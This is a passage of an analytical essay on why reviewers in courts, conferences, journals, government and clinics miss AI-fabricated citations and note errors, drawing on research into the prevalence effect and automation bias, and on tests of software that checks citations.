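A lower error rate has a drawback for reviewers, because people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 by asking volunteers to search displays for a target. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025).

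Suppose someone searches 1,000 displays in each condition and misses 35 of 500 targets in the first and three of ten in the second. Targets are fifty times rarer in the second condition, but misses fall only about twelvefold. If the same held for citations, better AI models would still reduce the number of fabrications that reviewers miss, but by less than the fall in the models' error rate suggests.

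Wolfe and Michael Van Wert later proposed two causes. When targets are rare, people give up searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they say a target is there. Their ability to tell targets from other things does not seem to change. Eye-tracking studies support both explanations. Searchers often never look directly at the rare target, and when they do, they are more likely to dismiss it.

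Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Sixty people recruited online each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some participants and in 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most analyses this accounted for most of the prevalence effect. The measure depends on people reporting their own thoughts honestly, and finding a T among Ls is duller than most legal work, but the result seems plausible for someone who spends an afternoon checking references.

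Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 test mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. They spread the cases over nine months to keep cancer at about 1% of the images. The radiologists missed 30% of the test cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a single session, where half the images showed cancer, and missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

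The two conditions differed in more than prevalence. In the second session, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues reasoned that this should have made them less careful, if anything, so it is unlikely to explain why they did better. That seems right, although people may also try harder when they know researchers are testing them.

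Data from a baggage-screening game suggest that detection falls even further when a particular target is extremely rare. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, compared this to reading mammograms, where any particular sign of cancer is much rarer than cancer itself. False citations also come in several kinds, and a clerk who has seen a few citations to non-existent cases may never have knowingly seen a real case with an altered quotation.

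### Does the prevalence effect apply to citations?

These experiments all involve searching images, which differs from checking citations in two ways. Anyone who looks at the right spot on a mammogram can see a tumour, but an invented citation can look exactly like a real one, so the reader has to open the source. A clerk working down a list also knows where every citation is, so there is no risk of failing to look in the right place.

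Rarity probably matters most before the check begins, when the reviewer decides whether to open the cited case. Suppose one brief in a hundred contains a false citation. If each brief has 30 citations and each citation takes five minutes to check, finding one bad brief would take a clerk about 250 hours on average. After six weeks of finding nothing, a sensible clerk with a ruling to draft will start skipping citations. This resembles the early quitting in Wolfe's experiments, although it is more a decision about how to use time than a failure of perception.

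Rarity can also affect how a reviewer interprets a failed search. If nearly all citations are genuine, the most likely explanation for a missing case may be that the database doesn't have it. That explanation is often correct, since Liu and colleagues could not find 132 genuine citations on CourtListener. Schwartz reasoned this way in *Mata* when he could not find the full Varghese decision. The experiments found the same reluctance to conclude that a rare target is present.

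Checking quotations is the closest parallel to visual search. Liu and colleagues created test items by replacing one or two words of a genuine quotation with synonyms. A person comparing the two versions by eye can overlook the error even though all of it is visible, especially after fifty quotations that matched.

Courts have an easier task than radiologists in one respect, because fabrications tend to cluster. In *Noland*, almost every case quotation in the brief was false. A reviewer who finds one false citation has reason to expect more in the same document, so the remaining errors are no longer rare events. But reviewers can miss errors even when they expect many. In *Payne*, Leslie went back through briefs that she knew were full of errors and still missed some.

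### Automation bias

The prevalence effect occurs whether a person or a machine produced the material. Automation bias, or too much trust in a machine's output, gives reviewers another reason to miss errors when a machine wrote the draft.

Before their experiment with two-person crews, Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier worked with Mark Burdick on *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), which tested people working alone. Participants did a simulated flight task with or without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was highly reliable but not perfect. People without it did better at monitoring. Those who had it missed events that it failed to report, and followed its advice even when it contradicted instruments they knew to be accurate.

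The result shows that people can use an aid instead of checking for themselves, when they are supposed to do both. It is not an argument against computers in general, since the aid was right most of the time. But that reliability can itself be a problem. People keep checking a tool if they catch it making a mistake every day, but after a hundred good answers they have little obvious reason to check the next one.

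*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on when lawyers can appropriately rely on AI, argues that such a record should not reassure anyone, because a judgment about one generated document does not generalise to another. This is a sound warning to the person signing a brief, since a good draft on Monday does not make the citations in Tuesday's draft real. But the paper goes too far in saying that statistical methods do not apply to generated documents. Liu and colleagues measured how often each ChatGPT model invented citations across many documents, and a lawyer can use such a rate to decide how much checking a tool needs, though not to identify which citations are false.

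In a court's review chain, automation bias mainly affects the person who uses the AI. Opposing counsel, the clerk and the judge usually don't know that AI wrote the text. They trust a lawyer's signature or a colleague's draft, so warning them about AI may not make them suspicious of the brief they are reading.

### What happens when people check AI drafts

Medicine has some evidence on professionals who correct machine-written text. The review *For the record* covers tools that listen to consultations and write the clinical notes. It reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

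That is a large improvement, and it is evidence against any general claim that people approve machine drafts without checking them. But the conditions made errors easier to catch. A clinician who was in the room can compare the note with what the patient said, while a clerk cannot rely on memory to check a case she has never read. Errors were also common, so the reviewers had good reason to expect them, yet they still missed some serious ones.

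The same review warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reader has to notice something that is not on the page. *From Process to Evidence* makes a similar point about legal drafts. A reviewer can check an invented citation, a misquotation or a misstated holding against a database such as Westlaw, but nothing in the text shows that a binding precedent or an important fact is missing. The paper concludes that a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work the tool was supposed to do. It mentions a New York judge who saw AI-generated filings ignore controlling decisions of the state's appeal court.

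The conclusion is right for a lawyer working alone. But in a contested case, the other side has a strong interest in citing the precedent that the draft left out, so a clerk who compares the two briefs may find the gap without repeating the research. This comparison fails when neither side cites the right authority or one side has no lawyer.

Health workers also reject many AI drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined how 75 health professionals in New York City used AI-drafted replies to patients between October 2023 and August 2024. They used only 19.4% of the drafts, though changing the AI's instructions raised the rate from 12% to 20%. The low rate could mean that staff were reading critically, but they may also have disliked the style or found it quicker to write their own replies. It also doesn't show how many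 errors they caught in the drafts they sent. The system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no response, and the researchers concluded that this added to the burden of review.

In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), public defenders, who represent people unable to pay for a lawyer, told interviewers that misleading summaries and wrong interpretations were harder to detect than obvious citation errors. One who had used the AI tools in Westlaw and LexisNexis said they produce "text that sounds reasonable" but often cite cases that do not support it. This defender gave the example of asking whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool might answer that the state's courts are split, describe the conditions under which one court would allow the defence, and cite a real case that does not support any of this.

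That answer would pass a quick check, because the case exists, the link works, and it is ordinary for a legal research tool to report that the law is divided. The lawyer discovered the error by reading the case. Another defender asked ChatGPT for a section of the Washington State code and got a wrong answer. Because this defender knew it was wrong, they found the right one fairly quickly by "babysitting" the tool. Interviews like these can't show how often lawyers miss such errors, because people can describe only the ones they noticed.

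### Can anything make a reviewer more careful?

Psychologists have tried many ways to reduce the prevalence effect, and most have failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) review several of these attempts in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* and report a more successful one of their own. Kunar and colleagues tested feedback, signed pledges and reminders of why the task mattered.

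| What the researchers tried | Effect on missed rare targets | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Making people wait before they could answer | Did not remove the effect | Becker and colleagues |
| Showing people which parts of the display they had not looked at | None | Becker and colleagues |
| Filming people as they searched | Better detection overall, but no smaller prevalence effect | Becker and colleagues |
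| Telling people, falsely, that they were missing about 40% of cancers | Fewer misses, more false alarms | Kunar and colleagues |
| Having people sign a pledge to do their best | Fewer misses with letters, no improvement with mammograms | Kunar and colleagues |
| Stressing the medical importance of the task | Fewer misses | Kunar and colleagues |
| Mixing in extra known targets and giving feedback on them | Fewer misses, if the known targets resembled the real ones | Becker and colleagues |

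The forced delay failed, which matters for courts because more time is the obvious remedy for overload. Extra time does not help a reviewer who has already stopped searching. A clerk with a free afternoon will catch more invented cases only if she uses it to look up the citations, and she may reasonably prefer to improve the ruling.

In Kunar's experiments, signing a pledge helped people who were looking for a meaningless letter but not people who were looking for cancer, possibly because the second group already took the task seriously and had little motivation to gain. The pledge resembles the certification a lawyer gives by signing a filing under Rule 11, and most lawyers presumably also believe they are doing their best when they sign. The experiments were small, however, with 20 people in each condition, and the participants had no training in reading mammograms.

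False feedback worked by making people more willing to report a cancer, without making them any better at telling cancers from normal tissue. That tradeoff is poor in breast screening, where a false alarm can mean further tests for a healthy woman, but it would be better in a court, where a clerk who wrongly suspects a genuine citation loses a few minutes looking it up. Courts can therefore tolerate reviewers who are too suspicious, provided they search before accusing anyone. Lying to clerks about their performance would be hard to justify, but telling them honestly what reviewers have missed might have some of the same effect.

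Accountability can reduce automation bias, as training partly did for flight crews. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants they would have to account for their overall performance, and others for the accuracy of their decisions. Both groups made fewer of the errors that automation encourages. Participants held accountable for other parts of the task did not improve in the same way, so the benefit seems to depend on what people have to answer for. Judges hold lawyers accountable for false citations mainly after somebody has found one, so a lawyer who thinks discovery unlikely may feel little pressure to check beforehand.

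The most practical method is to add targets whose location the organisers already know. Airports do this by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto scans of passengers' bags and telling the screener immediately afterwards that the image was a test. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies and that only one, bursts of frequent targets with feedback, helped people find more of the rare targets, though it also increased false alarms.

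Becker's team compared such a burst with test targets scattered throughout the task. Their 102 students searched for a T that appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. Both methods helped the students find more of the real targets, and neither noticeably increased false alarms. Later experiments suggested that the tests worked because they made targets seem more common, which made people look harder for things that resembled them. When students had to look for two letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it had appeared in the tests. A clerk who practises spotting non-existent cases may therefore get no better at noticing a false quotation from a real case.

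## Do other institutions' review chains fail in the same way?

Scientific conferences, government departments, clinics and banks also rely on people to check a document before it becomes official. Most of their review chains have no equivalent of opposing counsel, and some have only one reviewer. Errors got through for reasons similar to those in courts, but the people who eventually found them were often outsiders.

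### Peer review at NeurIPS

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sends each submission to at least three other researchers, who review it without pay. In January 2026, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues listed 100 references, from 53 accepted papers, that did not match any real publication (*GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*). They work for GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text and false references. The company ran its software on 4,841 accepted papers, and its staff checked the flagged references by hand.

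Some of the false references were crude. One named the authors as "John Doe and Jane Smith", and another as "Firstname Lastname and Others". A paper about measuring uncertainty in language models had 13 false references, three of them with XXXX in place of an identifying number.

Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 references by type. He judged 66 to be complete inventions, while 27 mixed real and false details, such as real authors with a title they never wrote. Four had a working identifier that led to a different, real paper. Ansari argues that combinations like these make a false reference look plausible enough to pass. That may explain why reviewers missed the subtler ones, but the reference containing "Firstname Lastname" would not have fooled anyone who read it, so most likely no reviewer did.

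He also traces one false reference to an earlier paper. The two papers share the unusual name NFL-BA and seem to be versions of the same work, so the researchers probably carried their own mistake from one draft to the next. He suggests instead that a language model had learned the reference from the earlier paper.

The NeurIPS board told Goldman that it had instructed reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations (*NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, 2026). But the review form in NeurIPS's *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025) asks about quality, clarity, significance and originality, not whether the references exist. Reviewers can rate themselves "fairly confident" even if they did not carefully check the mathematics or other details. The guidelines also advise caution about opening links in a paper, because a link may be unsafe or may record the reviewer's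 internet address. This sensible advice helps protect reviewers' anonymity, but it discourages one of the quickest ways to check a reference.

The organisers were also short of experienced people. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. The conference used 20,518 reviewers and recruited more first-time area chairs, who oversee the reviewers.

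Still, a basic check would not have taken long. With four reviews per paper, each reviewer would have had about four papers and nearly five weeks to read them. If each paper had 50 references and each search took a minute, looking up every title would have taken about three and a half hours. But the search would almost never have found anything. If one submission in a hundred contained a false reference, a reviewer who read four papers a year would come across one about every 25 years.

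### Did the company exaggerate?

GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding false references, and ICLR, another machine-learning conference, had already hired it to screen submissions. But academic researchers have found higher rates at similar conferences. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with at least one false reference. Half of those papers came from EMNLP 2025.

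The problem extends well beyond machine learning. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) reports on a scan of about 4,000 publications from five large publishers, which the journal Nature carried out with another vendor, Grounded AI. Reporters checked the 100 most suspicious publications by hand. They confirmed invalid references in 65, found that 22 were false alarms and could not settle the other 13. They did not check the few hundred others that the software rated somewhat risky, so 65 is a minimum for the whole set.

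In the largest search for individual false references, Maxim Topaz and colleagues checked 2.5 million biomedical papers in PubMed Central, a free archive. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). They published the study in The Lancet in May 2026.

| Who counted | What they searched | Papers with at least one false reference |
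|---|---|---|
| Shmatko and colleagues, for a vendor | 4,841 NeurIPS papers from 2025 | 1.1% |
| Sakai and colleagues, academics | Three language-processing conferences | 0.3% in 2024, 2.6% in 2025 |
| Naddaf and Quill, journalists with a vendor | About 4,000 publications from 2025 | At least 1.6% |
| Topaz and colleagues, academics | 2.5 million biomedical papers | 0.04% in 2023, 0.22% in 2025, 0.36% in early 2026 |

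The Lancet figures are probably much too low. Yin estimates that PubMed Central gained about 8,140 hallucinated references in August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz's team found in more than three years of papers. Topaz's team compared each reference with the record its identifier led to. This left out about 29 million of the 126 million references, and invented references are especially likely to lack a working identifier. Yin searched for titles and measured how much the share without a match had risen since before ChatGPT. That method catches more inventions, but it may also count real papers whose titles an AI tool has garbled.

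The Lancet count also contains some false alarms. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) gives the system's precision as 91%, which would mean that about 360 of the 4,046 flagged references are genuine. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, said the Lancet letter gave too few details of its method. These doubts affect the estimated number of fabrications more than the trend, since every study that compared years found a steep rise. In computing education, for example, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed three false references in one conference's 2025 proceedings and 17 in the next year's.

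### What journals catch and what they correct

Yin's data also show that two scientific checks missed most hallucinated references. Moderators at arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, let through an estimated 78.8% of non-existent references. Their job is not to audit reference lists, and they probably stopped the rest mainly by rejecting papers that were poor in other ways. Yin also followed 2,241 biology papers from bioRxiv, a similar site, into journals, where about 85% of the hallucinated references remained after peer review and editing.

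Joe Shockman, Grounded AI's chief executive, told Naddaf and Quill that his software flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published papers. This more encouraging figure suggests that publishers stop most of them. Shockman sells to those publishers, and a flag is not a confirmed fabrication. Still, his finding and Yin's could both be right, because Yin followed only papers that journals accepted, whereas Shockman's comparison includes papers they rejected. Journals may reject many bad papers but rarely fix the references in those they accept.

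When Topaz's team did its audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the published papers with fabricated references, partly because there is no agreement on what the action should be. Two former medical journal editors, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, argued in The Lancet for retracting any paper with a hallucinated reference. Topaz prefers a correction when one or two false references are incidental to the findings, which he thinks is often the case, and a retraction when the conclusions depend on them. In one surgical article, 18 of 30 references were fabricated.

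The same disagreement arose over NeurIPS. According to Shmatko and colleagues, its policy allows the organisers to revoke a paper over hallucinated references. The board replied that false references do not necessarily invalidate a paper, because a researcher might have asked a chatbot only to format a real reference. A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), took the reply as a sign of uncertainty and asked what a single false reference implies about the rest of a paper.

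Topaz's distinction seems fair for papers already published, since a decorative reference and false evidence do different amounts of harm. But the board's innocent explanation does not cover references to papers that do not exist, which were the majority by Ansari's count.

The organisers of ACL, one of the language conferences in Sakai's study, were stricter in 2026. Reviewers had already found many non-existent references, and the organisers had rejected those submissions. The organisers then ran a separate check on the final versions of accepted papers, using software to flag references and assigning senior people to confirm each problem. ACL (2026) reports that this check found more than 100 further papers with non-existent references that peer review had missed, and that the organisers rejected all of these papers before publication. Authors could resubmit in the normal way.

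### A consultant's report and a children's health report

In December 2024, the Australian employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review a computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers. City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report* calls the review an "independent assurance review", so it was itself meant to be a check on that system. The report came out on July 4, 2025.

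Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, read Deloitte's report and found more than a dozen fabrications attributed to his colleagues, according to Cyber Daily. He alerted journalists, who reported the errors in August. *Deloitte AI report* (2025) mentions three non-existent academic references and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. On October 3, the department replaced the report with a version that removed more than a dozen false references and footnotes. The new version also disclosed the use of AI, according to The Nightly's *Law lecturer Christopher Rudge slams Deloitte’s government-funded report written with AI*. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, which Ansari puts at A$98,000. The contract was worth about A$440,000.

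Deloitte and the department could each have caught the false references before publication. The department was in much the same position as a judge with a proposed order. It had paid specialists to do the work and had little reason to look up their footnotes. Rudge had an advantage over both because he knew the supposed authors and their work.

In the United States, a commission led by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. released its "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health on May 22, 2025. Kennedy said it used "gold-standard" science. A week later, NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist* showed that some of the report's sources did not exist. Undark's republication of the article, *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (2025), gives the number as seven. The reporters also found broken links and misstated conclusions. Katherine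 Keyes, an epidemiologist listed as first author of a study on adolescent anxiety, was surprised to hear of it and told them she had not written it.

The reporters spent five days on the report's 522 citations, according to Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.’s ‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Fake Studies*. At five minutes per citation, the rate assumed earlier for a law clerk, one person would need about 43 hours, or just over five working days. More than one reporter took part, so they probably spent longer on each citation. Still, a federal department could easily have spared someone for a week before publishing a report it expected to shape national policy.

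The White House press secretary called the errors "formatting issues" and promised an update, according to WORLD's *MAHA report cites nonexistent sources, news outlet says*. The White House did not treat them as a failure of review. Formatting could explain a broken link, but not a citation to a study that nobody wrote. Judge Wingate had similarly described invented evidence as "clerical" errors. It is not established that AI produced the seven false sources, though they resemble the ones that chatbots invent.

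### Notes that doctors sign

AI scribes draft a doctor's notes from a visit. The doctor does the final check, correcting the draft and signing it into the patient's record. This chain usually has only one reviewer, but she was present at the visit. She also has a stronger reason to care about her own patient's record than a conference reviewer has to care about a single citation in a long list.

Doctors do catch errors this way, some of them absurd. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, Dutch-speaking heart specialists describe a scribe that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg* (plant care). Another draft advised a heart patient to "continue chemotherapy" after the patient had mentioned a history of cancer. The chemotherapy error is more dangerous because the sentence is normal in a medical record and seems wrong only to someone who knows what the doctor recommended.

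Measured error rates depend on what researchers count.

| Source | What researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond human ears*, a review | Studies with relatively low rates | Hallucination rates of about 1% to 3% |
| *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* | Six scribes for primary care | None consistently free of errors, and all six left things out |
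| *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* | A scribe with a camera, in simulated medication histories | 46 of 2,160 data points wrong (2%) |

*Beyond human ears* reports hallucinations that include physical examinations that never took place and diagnoses nobody made. In the test of the camera-equipped scribe, one of the 46 errors was recording a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies.

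These are mostly errors in drafts. To learn how many reach the record, researchers would have to check signed notes, but they usually ask the doctors instead. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes over two months in 2024 and rated 356 of them for errors. Doctors in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* considered their scribe safe if someone checked each note before submitting it, but this evidence also came from doctors auditing their own notes. A doctor who overlooks an invented examination when signing a note may overlook it again when rating the note, so these studies probably undercount the errors that reach the record.

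The rates are also low enough to make checking dull. The 31 physicians produced about 240 notes each. If 2% of drafts contained a hallucination, each doctor would have met about five in two months. Hallucinations would then be far more common than false references are for a NeurIPS reviewer, but still rare enough for the prevalence effect to be a concern.

Having been at the visit does not help a doctor catch an error in an AI scribe's note if the doctor heard the same error from the interpreter. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two products on simulated visits in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One product carried 11 of them into the note and the other carried 12. The rate was much higher for mistakes in translating the patient's words.

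| Whose words the interpreter got wrong | First product | Second product |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's | 8 of 10 mistakes reached the note | 10 of 10 |
| The doctor's | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The simulation is small, but the pattern makes sense. When the interpreter misreports what the patient said, a doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language hears only the mistaken version. The draft then matches the doctor's memory, so the doctor can't find the error by reading it carefully. Swain and Guttmann's tax preparer, who worked from a false list of expenses, was in the same position.

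Nobody seems to have measured how long such errors last in a record. They could last for years, because the next doctor normally trusts a signed note and may copy parts of it into a new one. An outsider is unlikely to find them, since medical records are private. The patient has a motive to catch them and would know if a recorded examination never happened, but she would have to read the note and feel able to challenge it.

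### Robo-signing

Reviewers approved documents without reading them long before chatbots existed. During the American housing crisis, mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments for lenders, were foreclosing on a record number of homes. In many states a servicer has to go to court to foreclose. It files an affidavit, a sworn statement from an employee who claims to know that the borrower has defaulted and how much is owed. If the borrower does not contest the facts, a judge can rule for the servicer without a trial.

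Employees signed these affidavits in bulk without checking them, which became known as robo-signing. *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011), by three bank regulators (the Federal Reserve, OCC and OTS), found inaccurate affidavits, too few trained staff and poor oversight of the lawyers involved, according to a summary by the FDIC, which insures American bank deposits. Hondo&Harley (2011) posted a list of the review's findings on a bankers' forum, in *OCC Foreclosure Management Guidance*. The list includes signers who lacked the knowledge they swore to have, and improper notarisation. A notary is supposed to confirm that the signer swore to the document in person.

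So an affidavit could pass a signer, a notary, the servicer's lawyer and a judge without anyone comparing it with the loan file. The last three each relied on the signer's oath. The servicers' own auditors had also missed the weaknesses.

In June 2010, Thomas Cox, a retired lawyer volunteering for a homeowner in Maine, helped expose the practice when he questioned Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of GMAC Mortgage, under oath. Stephan admitted signing thousands of documents a month without verifying what they said. Cox did what courts expect of opposing counsel. But most borrowers in foreclosure had no lawyer and never contested the case, so usually nobody was there to question the documents.

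The Federal Reserve OIG's *Audit of the Board's Actions to Analyze Mortgage Foreclosure Processing Risks* (2012) dates the regulators' own review to the fall of 2010, after the problems had become public. In April 2011, regulators ordered 14 large servicers to pay independent consultants to re-examine foreclosures from 2009 and 2010, according to the OCC (2011), one of those regulators. The servicers began sending letters to 4 million borrowers, American Banker reported. The file-by-file review was slow and expensive, and in January 2013 regulators ended it for most servicers in return for payments to borrowers. Servicers could have checked each foreclosure before completing it for a fraction of the cost, and GAO notes that OCC guidance issued that April requires them to do so.

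Robo-signed affidavits were often false in a different way from AI-written briefs. Many of the borrowers had fallen behind, and the loan file might have supported much of what the affidavit said about the debt, but the employee's claim to have personal knowledge of it was false. LoDuca's signature in *Mata* had the same defect, because it certified an inquiry that he had not made.

### Who looked, and why

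| Chain | Assigned reviewers | Who exposed the errors | How long they stood | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | Three or more researchers per paper, plus area chairs | A company that sells detection software | Four months after acceptance | The board said it needed to study the implications |
| ACL 2026 | Reviewers, then the organisers | The organisers | Caught before publication | More than 100 papers rejected |
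| Deloitte report | The firm and the department | A legal academic | Three months | A new version and a partial refund |
| "Make America Healthy Again" report | The commission and its staff | Reporters | One week | A promise to update the report |
| AI-drafted clinical notes | The doctor who signs | Usually the same doctor, if anyone | Unknown | The doctor edits the draft |
| Robo-signed affidavits | Signer, notary, lawyer, judge | A borrower's lawyer, among others | A year or more for some | Regulators' orders and payments to borrowers |

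In four of the six rows, the person who exposed the errors had a motive that the assigned reviewers lacked. GPTZero wanted customers, the reporters wanted a story, Rudge recognised his colleagues' names, and Cox had a client who could lose her home. The assigned reviewers were mostly checking other things, such as whether a paper was original or whether a report met its brief.

As with court orders, though, the public seldom hears about the errors that assigned reviewers stop. Alison Johnston, who edits a political economy journal, told Naddaf and Quill that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 over fake references. ICLR's organisers rejected papers for the same reason but would not say how many. Like the ACL organisers, Johnston and the ICLR organisers had decided to look specifically for false references. Assigned reviewers can evidently catch them when checking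 for them is part of the job.

Outsiders are a poor substitute for reviewers because they choose what to check. A report with a cabinet secretary's name on it attracted reporters willing to spend five days on its footnotes, and they exposed it within a week. Almost nobody has a reason to check an ordinary biomedical paper that closely, except perhaps someone named in a false reference. In early 2026, Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse, received an automatic alert that a dental journal had cited him. He did not recognise the reference and reported it, and the journal corrected it two months later.

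Invented court cases do not usually have a living author who gets a citation alert. Even in science, this safeguard is limited. Yin found that names in hallucinated references were less likely than names in real ones to match an existing researcher. Those that did match tended to belong to prolific and highly cited people, who get so many alerts that they may not read them.

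## Can software do the checking?

GPTZero found false references in NeurIPS papers by running software over thousands of them, and a court could do the same with every brief it receives. How well this works depends on what the software is checking. A program only has to find a cited case in a database to confirm that it exists, but it needs the text of the opinion to check a quotation. It has to interpret the opinion to tell whether the case supports the claim, because a lawyer can paraphrase a ruling accurately or reuse its phrases while reversing the result.

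### Looking up the case

The Free Law Project, which runs CourtListener, offers a free citation lookup service that other software can use. The service takes up to about fifty pages of text, finds the citations, and matches them to court opinions. Its database had nearly ten million citations at launch, according to Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup API* (2024), and now has 18,119,492, according to the group's *Citation Lookup and Verification API*.

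Software can look up a citation, and the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the surrounding writing is. In *Torres Campos*, the citation given for Twigg, 34 Cal.3d 926, leads to People v. Mozingo. A program that compares the two names can report the mismatch.

A failed lookup is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 different citations from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022, and CourtListener had no match for 2,854 of them. Most of the unmatched citations used Westlaw's or Lexis's own numbering. A lookup can also fail because a lawyer cited a page in the middle of a case instead of its first page. A program that treated every unmatched citation as fake would have wrongly flagged about one in ten of the citations in the briefs.

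### The Princeton test

Liu and colleagues tested how well language models catch all these kinds of error, using 1,300 short excerpts. They took 1,000 from real appeal briefs and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 were case summaries that language models had written for an earlier study, and only 42 of those were correct. In total, 1,107 of the 4,499 citations were false.

The researchers ran five models on 390 of the excerpts. Each model worked first without tools and then as an agent that could take up to 30 steps to look up citations, open opinions and search the web. GPT-5 did best. It took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, although a typical excerpt had only two citations, and it spent more than a third of those steps searching inside opinions it had already found. The tools raised its recall, the share of errors it flagged, from 58.2% to 84.4%.

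GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and is no longer a leading model. The researchers also tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, in Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent software.

| | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent cases found | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched names found | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page numbers found | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotations found | 95.2% | 71.7% |
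| Misrepresented content found | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Recall, all errors | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| F1 score | 55.0% | 68.8% |

Precision is the share of flags that are real errors. The F1 score is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, so a low figure for either one lowers the score. GPT-5's F1 score is 2 × 0.408 × 0.844 / (0.408 + 0.844), or 0.55.

The researchers scored each flagged passage, not each excerpt as a whole. GPT-5 found 265 of the 314 errors in the test excerpts. Only 40.8% of its flags were correct, which implies about 650 flags and roughly 385 false alarms, or about one false alarm per excerpt. Claude Code raised only about 60 false alarms but missed more errors. Many of the errors it missed were wrong page numbers, which are usually the least harmful kind. Excluding page-number errors, GPT-5 found 91% of the errors and Claude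 Code found about three-quarters.

GPT-5's perfect score on non-existent cases probably overstates its ability to spot them. The researchers created those citations by adding random numbers to law reports that do not exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th", whereas chatbots usually attribute invented cases to a real series. But the misquotations in the test were harder to spot than many real ones, because only a word or two had changed.

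More than a third of GPT-5's misses happened because it ran out of steps. It often repeated a failed search instead of concluding that the case did not exist. Allowing more steps would help, but whole briefs are much longer than these excerpts. One that the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations.

Newer models have since overtaken both GPT-5 and Opus 4.8, but nobody seems to have published their scores on this test. The newer models would probably read opinions better and waste fewer steps, but they would still struggle with page numbers, because about a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text.

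### What happens when errors are rare

About a quarter of the citations in the Princeton test were false. Real filings presumably contain a much smaller share, which would lower the software's precision even if it worked just as well, because there would be more genuine citations to flag by mistake for every false one.

This estimate of the effect assumes that each flag concerns one citation. Of every 1,000 citations in the test, 246 were false and 754 were genuine. GPT-5 would catch 84.4% of the false ones, or 208. At 40.8% precision, it would raise 509 flags in total, so it would also flag 301 of the 754 genuine citations, a false-alarm rate of 40%. The same calculation for Claude Code gives 6.4%. The table keeps these rates fixed and changes only the number of false citations.

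| False citations per 1,000 | GPT-5: caught / false alarms | GPT-5 precision | Claude Code: caught / false alarms | Claude Code precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 246 (the test) | 208 / 301 | 41% | 154 / 49 | 76% |
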